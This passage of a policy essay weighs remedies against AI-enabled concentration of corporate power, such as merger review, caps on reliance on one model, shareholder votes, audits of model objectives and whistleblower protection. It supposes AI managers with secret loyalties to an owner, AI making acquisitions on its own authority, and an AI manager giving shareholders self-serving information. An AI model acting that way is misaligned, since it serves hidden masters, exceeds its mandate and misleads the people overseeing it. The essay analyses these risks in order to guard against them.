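Merger review is already law and can stop a company from gaining power by buying competitors. It can't stop a company from growing by copying its own AI workers, and it may not cover deals that license a start-up's technology and hire its staff. Reviewers also need forecasts they can trust. In a scenario by 80,000 Hours, a president proposes to block a merger that would give one company control of 60% of the computing power for American AI. One of the merging companies has seats on a council whose economic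 models predict disaster, and the proposal fails. A competition authority could guard against this by using AI systems that neither company built. It could measure shares of computing power as well as sales, because computing power limits how many AI workers a company can run.

Limiting how many rival companies one model may run would reduce both their dependence on that model and the reach of any secret loyalty it has. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A similar rule for companies could cap the share of a market run by managers based on one model, though some companies would have to accept a worse manager. Regulators would also have to check which model each product uses, since several apparently different systems could come from one compromised model.

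Requiring humans to vote on mergers would prevent an AI manager from making acquisitions on its own authority. Delaware already requires a vote by the directors. Also requiring a vote by the acquirer's shareholders on every large cash deal would address the classic form of empire building by managers. A shareholder vote would not stop a controlling owner, who would win it, and it would achieve little if the shareholders' only information came from the AI manager that had proposed the deal.

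Audits of objectives would address secret loyalties and badly chosen goals. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that auditors should inspect training data as well as question the finished model. Davidson and colleagues also call for security that not even senior executives can bypass. But an AI manager that openly put its founder first would pass an audit for hidden aims. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to limit what an owner may order, for example by requiring AI managers to refuse illegal instructions.

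None of these measures would do much about gradual disempowerment, in which people can lose influence even if companies obey every rule. Kulveit and colleagues see most of the available remedies as stopgaps. Requiring that people, not AI, make certain decisions can slow the process, but companies and countries that keep people in charge may fall behind those that don't.

80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight could prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. If a legislature, courts and outside auditors shared oversight, it would be harder for one person to take control of it than if a single agency had access to every leading model.

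Protecting whistleblowers would preserve employees' ability to expose misconduct, which is the first check that automation removes. 80,000 Hours recommends this protection but says nobody knows how much of the problem its whole list of remedies would solve. The protection helps only while a company still employs people who know what its AI systems are doing. In the earlier example, reducing that group from 50 people to three cuts the chance of exposure from 92% to 14%. Lawmakers could require AI companies to keep a minimum number of employees with access to the most capable systems and to records of what executives ask those systems to do. They would have to pass this rule before the companies replace those employees.
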